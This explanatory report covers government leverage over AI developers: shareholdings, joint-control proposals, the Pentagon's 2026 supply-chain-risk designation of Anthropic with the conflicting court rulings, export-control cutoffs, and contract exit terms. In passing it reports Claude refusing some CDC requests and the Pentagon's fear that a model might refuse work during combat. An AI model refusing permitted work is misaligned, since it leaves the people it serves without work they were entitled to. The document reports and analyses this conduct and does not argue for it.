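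Some Chinese AI developers have ordinary state investors. Zhipu, for example, raised money in 2025 from funds belonging to several Chinese cities. DeepSeek relied through 2025 on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and had no known state shareholder. In spring 2026 the press reported talks about DeepSeek's first outside investment, with a state-backed chip fund among the possible investors, but it remains unconfirmed whether any state fund owns part of the company. China's company register would normally list direct shareholders, though a state fund could also invest through a partnership whose members are harder to trace. Even without shares, the Chinese government can influence DeepSeek through licensing and the draft export controls on large models.

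### Proposals for joint public control

Shareholdings give one government influence over one company. Some researchers would instead have several governments jointly control the most capable systems.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share its benefits and enforce a ban on such work elsewhere. This would remove the competition between companies and much of the pressure to accept a provider's terms. The main objection, as with a single Western project, is that it would concentrate power, because a government that gained control of the consortium would face no rival system of similar ability.

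Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of Forethought, suggested a less sweeping model in 2025, based on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The United States founded Intelsat with other countries in 1964 and at first held 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the United States could block any of them but needed some partners' support to pass one. Later rules limited each member to 40% of the votes. The United States could lead a similar AI project and offer allies votes in exchange for money, electricity or chip-making equipment. But such a project would probably leave out China, which might respond by speeding up its own programme.

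European proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, would have countries jointly fund and govern a research centre. Its members could decide together whether to publish a model or keep the weights secret. But they would control only what their own centre built, and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek could continue developing their own models. If the centre fell behind these companies, it would have little influence over the systems that worried its founders.

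Governments could also extend the golden share to AI. A public body might hold one in each leading developer, with a veto over selling the company or moving its best model's weights abroad. This would cost far less than building a new laboratory and leave daily research to the company. It would be difficult to decide who should use the veto. A president could use it to punish a developer that refused a military contract. An independent trustee would be safer from political pressure but harder for voters to remove.

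## Refusal, withdrawal and termination

The US government put pressure on Anthropic without owning shares in it. After the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, officials tried to end its business with every federal agency and every company that works for the military. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether officials could do this.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

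Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he told them that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. He then gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. If they refused, he said, he might designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its contracts and its contractors' work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

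The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. The Pentagon routinely uses it to get ahead of commercial customers for parts and materials, and in 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. If filling the order makes a company late for another customer, the Act protects it from that customer's claim for damages.

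The Act is much better suited to demanding priority than to demanding different terms. If Anthropic had been short of computing capacity, officials could have used the Act to put the Pentagon's order first. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were among those terms, and that a model retrained to refuse less would be a new product. Government lawyers could have replied that the Act also lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Neither argument reached a court, because Hegseth chose the other threat.

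An order under the Act would also not have changed how the copies of Claude Gov already on military networks behaved. The two limits on Claude Gov, the version for national security users, existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what military users asked. The order could still have freed the Pentagon from those terms and secured future versions of the model.

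At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both work for the Pentagon, from selling Anthropic computing capacity.

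### Designations under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. One is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed after worrying in 2010 that hostile powers could tamper with the military's computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The statutes define supply chain risk in slightly different words, and the two court cases depended largely on that difference.

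| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | A person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Exclude the supplier from its contracts and subcontracts |
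| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Many civilian agencies had already acted on the president's post. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the State Department began to drop Anthropic's products. An Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about doing business with it.

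On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The day before, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had emailed Anthropic about a new contract that "we are very close here". He had also written the risk assessment behind the designation, in which he called the company hostile.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

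Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against the government on most points in August. Her decision rests on free speech, the wording of the statute and the procedure Hegseth followed.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Michael's assessment supplied much of the evidence on the last point. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

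The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract in silence. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If that were true, signing the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation.

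Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she found no reason to think it would tamper with its models. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To replace it, the company has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Michael had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic might well switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger from updates.

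The procedure was also poor. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not do so. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Hegseth relied on one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

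Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had signalled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

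Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that FASCSA, unlike section 3252, does not require one. It reasoned that a model that might refuse to work during combat could cost lives whatever its developer intended, so possible unreliability was enough to justify the decision.

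The majority relied on two incidents as evidence of unreliability. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had reportedly questioned whether its terms allowed a particular military operation. Both incidents look weaker as evidence in the California record. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second incident involved a comment by an unnamed executive to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

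The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found no causal connection between the two. It found that the Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term that the military considered essential. It also thought the outbreak of the Iran war within days justified the rushed procedure (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

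Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as section 3252 and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully. Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, which describe sabotage and malicious interference.

The bare text can support the majority's reading, since a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is, in an ordinary sense, manipulating how it works. But every AI developer trains its models, can change the next version and builds in some refusals. If that ability is enough, the statute does little to help the Pentagon tell a dangerous supplier from a difficult one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling would also cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills, or a transport contractor that will not send staff into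 a war zone without protection.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It claims that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They had served under presidents of both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. According to MeriTalk, they argued that a proper assessment identifies a specific threat and weighs alternatives before anyone decides, but Hegseth had announced the result four days before signing the determination. They also warned that no developer could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk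 designation".

That warning probably overstates the effect of the ruling, since OpenAI still has written and technical limits in its own agreement. But developers now know that the Pentagon designated an American company that refused to give up its limits. This may affect their negotiations over new limits even if the Pentagon never designates another.

In its 18 November response, the government told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026). That is hard to accept when two courts have read similar statutes so differently, although the difference in wording gives the government some basis for its argument. Full courts rarely grant requests for rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed panels that sided with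 the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 4 December, the court had apparently not decided.

### Who can still use Claude

The remaining designation covers the Pentagon's own purchases and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling removed the president's wider ban, so civilian agencies may buy Claude, though none has to. According to press reports in the court record, NASA and the NSA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model for finding security flaws, in April while the case continued, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

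The military also kept using Claude. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By November, Michael said the Pentagon did not use it for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses.

Contractors face the most uncertainty about what they may do. The Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's register of contractors by mid-October, and Steptoe says such an order is necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. Contractors whose agreements include the FASCSA clauses may have to find and report any use of Claude in government work, and stop it if told to. A shipbuilder that uses Claude to check submarine drawings is clearly exposed, but it is less certain whether using Claude in its payroll office would also expose it, because payroll supports the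 whole company.

Anthropic had estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. It went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the surviving designation has not crippled it. The valuation is little evidence of what the original bans would have done, because Lin had suspended most of them within a month. A smaller developer with a few large defence customers might have failed before the first ruling.

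### Cutting off access without a contract

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. The order showed that the government could interrupt a model's use without relying on any purchase.

The department acted through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require companies to get a licence before sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Under the department's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. It is unclear which of its powers the department used against Anthropic.

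Anthropic might have had a decent case against the order. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the weights, and the department itself used to advise that selling computing capacity is not an export. But the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on reviewing agency action, which was the basis for much of Anthropic's California victory. Anthropic could still have brought constitutional claims, but these are harder to win.

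The suspension ended when the department lifted its restrictions, but this did not settle whether the department could impose them again. A developer can reduce the damage from such restrictions by building a reliable way to verify who its customers are. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, it could have cut off only foreign nationals.

The government also disrupted its own work. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 24 June 2026). An agency that plans for a supplier's refusal may therefore also need to plan for another part of the government restricting its access.

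A less formal kind of control followed in July. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing a small group of partners for early access to their strongest cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that their choices now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. After the June order, a developer could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse.

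### What happens when an agreement ends

Exit terms vary a great deal between the kinds of resource that developers and agencies depend on.

| Arrangement | Warning before it ends | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 | 90 days, with notice possible from January or March 2027 | Its weights and data, if it copies them in time |
| EuroHPC Large Scale award | The end date is known from the start | The trained model |
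| Llama 4 licence, after a breach | None that the user can count on | Nothing, because it must delete the model |
| Kimi K3 licence | It has no termination clause | Its copy of the weights |
| Civilian agency contract under the GSA clause | Five business days after the contractor learns that a provider will retire a model | Its data and custom work, but not the base model |
| The Pentagon's removal of Claude | 180 days | Nothing after removal |

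Officials can usually end an ordinary federal contract whenever it suits them, as long as they pay for the work done and some of the cost of stopping. The contractor has no matching right, and must normally keep working during a dispute over a claim. The Pentagon signed a different type of contract with the leading AI developers, called an other transaction agreement, in which the parties can negotiate both termination rights and the duty to keep working. The Pentagon could therefore have ended its agreement with Anthropic through an ordinary contract decision, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

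A developer that loses access to a cluster can copy its model weights quickly. A file the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Training data and saved work can be far larger. Copying 10 petabytes over the same link would take 93 days, slightly longer than Anthropic's notice period. A link ten times as fast would take nine days, so the developer should secure the right to use one before it signs.

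If the developer needs eight months to find and prepare a replacement cluster of the same size but gets only 90 days' notice, it will go without that capacity for about five months. A second supplier that can immediately take half the work would let the developer keep serving half its customers during that gap, and eight months' notice would close the gap completely. The owner also needs to promise that the developer will keep its full share of electricity during the notice period. Otherwise, the owner could force the developer out early by slowing the machines.

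The weights may also remain on the owner's disks. A contract can require the owner to erase them, but the developer cannot easily check that it has. A better protection is to keep the stored weights encrypted from the start and hold the key elsewhere. When the lease ends, the developer destroys the cluster's copy of the key, and whatever remains on the disks is useless. Encryption does not help if someone copied the weights while the model was running, since most chips have to decrypt them to run it.

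An agency that loses a model has to rework the tasks its staff built around how that model behaves. Suppose a military command uses Claude for 40 tasks, from summarising reports to checking supply orders, and a team needs three weeks to rewrite the instructions for one task and test a replacement model. Four teams would take 30 weeks, or 210 days, so eight tasks would be unfinished when the Pentagon's 180-day limit ran out. If the command had already tested a second model on half the tasks, the same teams would finish in 15 weeks.

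Where the model runs matters as much as the notice period. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it off on the last day of the contract or earlier. A copy on the agency's own network keeps working, as Claude Gov did, but gets no more fixes. The developer then has to worry about whether that copy will be deleted, as it does with a cluster owner. Anthropic cannot see into the classified networks where Claude runs, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to delete every copy, unless the contract let someone with a security clearance check.

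An agency pays for a second supplier even in years when nothing goes wrong, because its staff have to test both models after every update. It can limit the cost by keeping a second supplier only for tasks it could not suspend for a few months. For other tasks, a long notice period is cheaper.

### Should a supplier be able to withdraw during operations?

The Pentagon argues first that soldiers depend on the system. A commander who has planned an operation around a model cannot replace it overnight, and a supplier that could switch it off would have a say in whether the operation went ahead. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. Still, if Michael's account is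 right, the rule would have worked badly in an emergency.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made the democratic version of the argument in its response to the California ruling. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a company that gains from "becoming embedded in military systems" and then keeps a private veto over lawful operations.

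Developers can answer that Anthropic never tried to withdraw a working model. It refused new terms, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and could not shut down the copies on military networks. When a company declines to sell the next version, the customer keeps everything it has already received. Developers can also point out that some withdrawals protect soldiers. If a developer finds that a new version confuses ambulances with military trucks, the responsible course is to stop its use quickly, and a rule that forbids this until an official approves could lead to deaths.

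A developer's case for withdrawal is weakest when it has let an agency come to depend on a model that runs on the developer's servers, then wants to cut off access over a disagreement. The developer could have set limits before signing, and a sudden stop may harm people who had no part in the dispute. Its case is much stronger when it only wants to stop supplying new versions, because forcing a company to keep developing a product for a use it opposes goes well beyond ensuring that an operation can finish safely.

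A contract can set different terms for termination and for dangerous faults. It could require the supplier to keep the current version running for 180 days after either side gives notice, under the existing limits, with no duty to provide a new one. It could also let the supplier suspend a version with a dangerous fault after warning the commander, who could keep it running if stopping it would be worse.

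Both sides could object to a requirement that the developer keep the model running for 180 days. If the Pentagon used the model to track Americans in breach of the contract, the developer would have to keep providing it while it disputed the breach. The contract would therefore have to provide for a quick decision on such a claim, perhaps by a judge with a security clearance. The Pentagon could object that wars last longer than 180 days, but a second supplier would be there to take over.

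President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security gives the supplier less freedom than this. Its ban on disabling or modifying military systems without approval may still apply after a contract ends. A developer that signs now should ask for a date after which it may stop running the model without permission.
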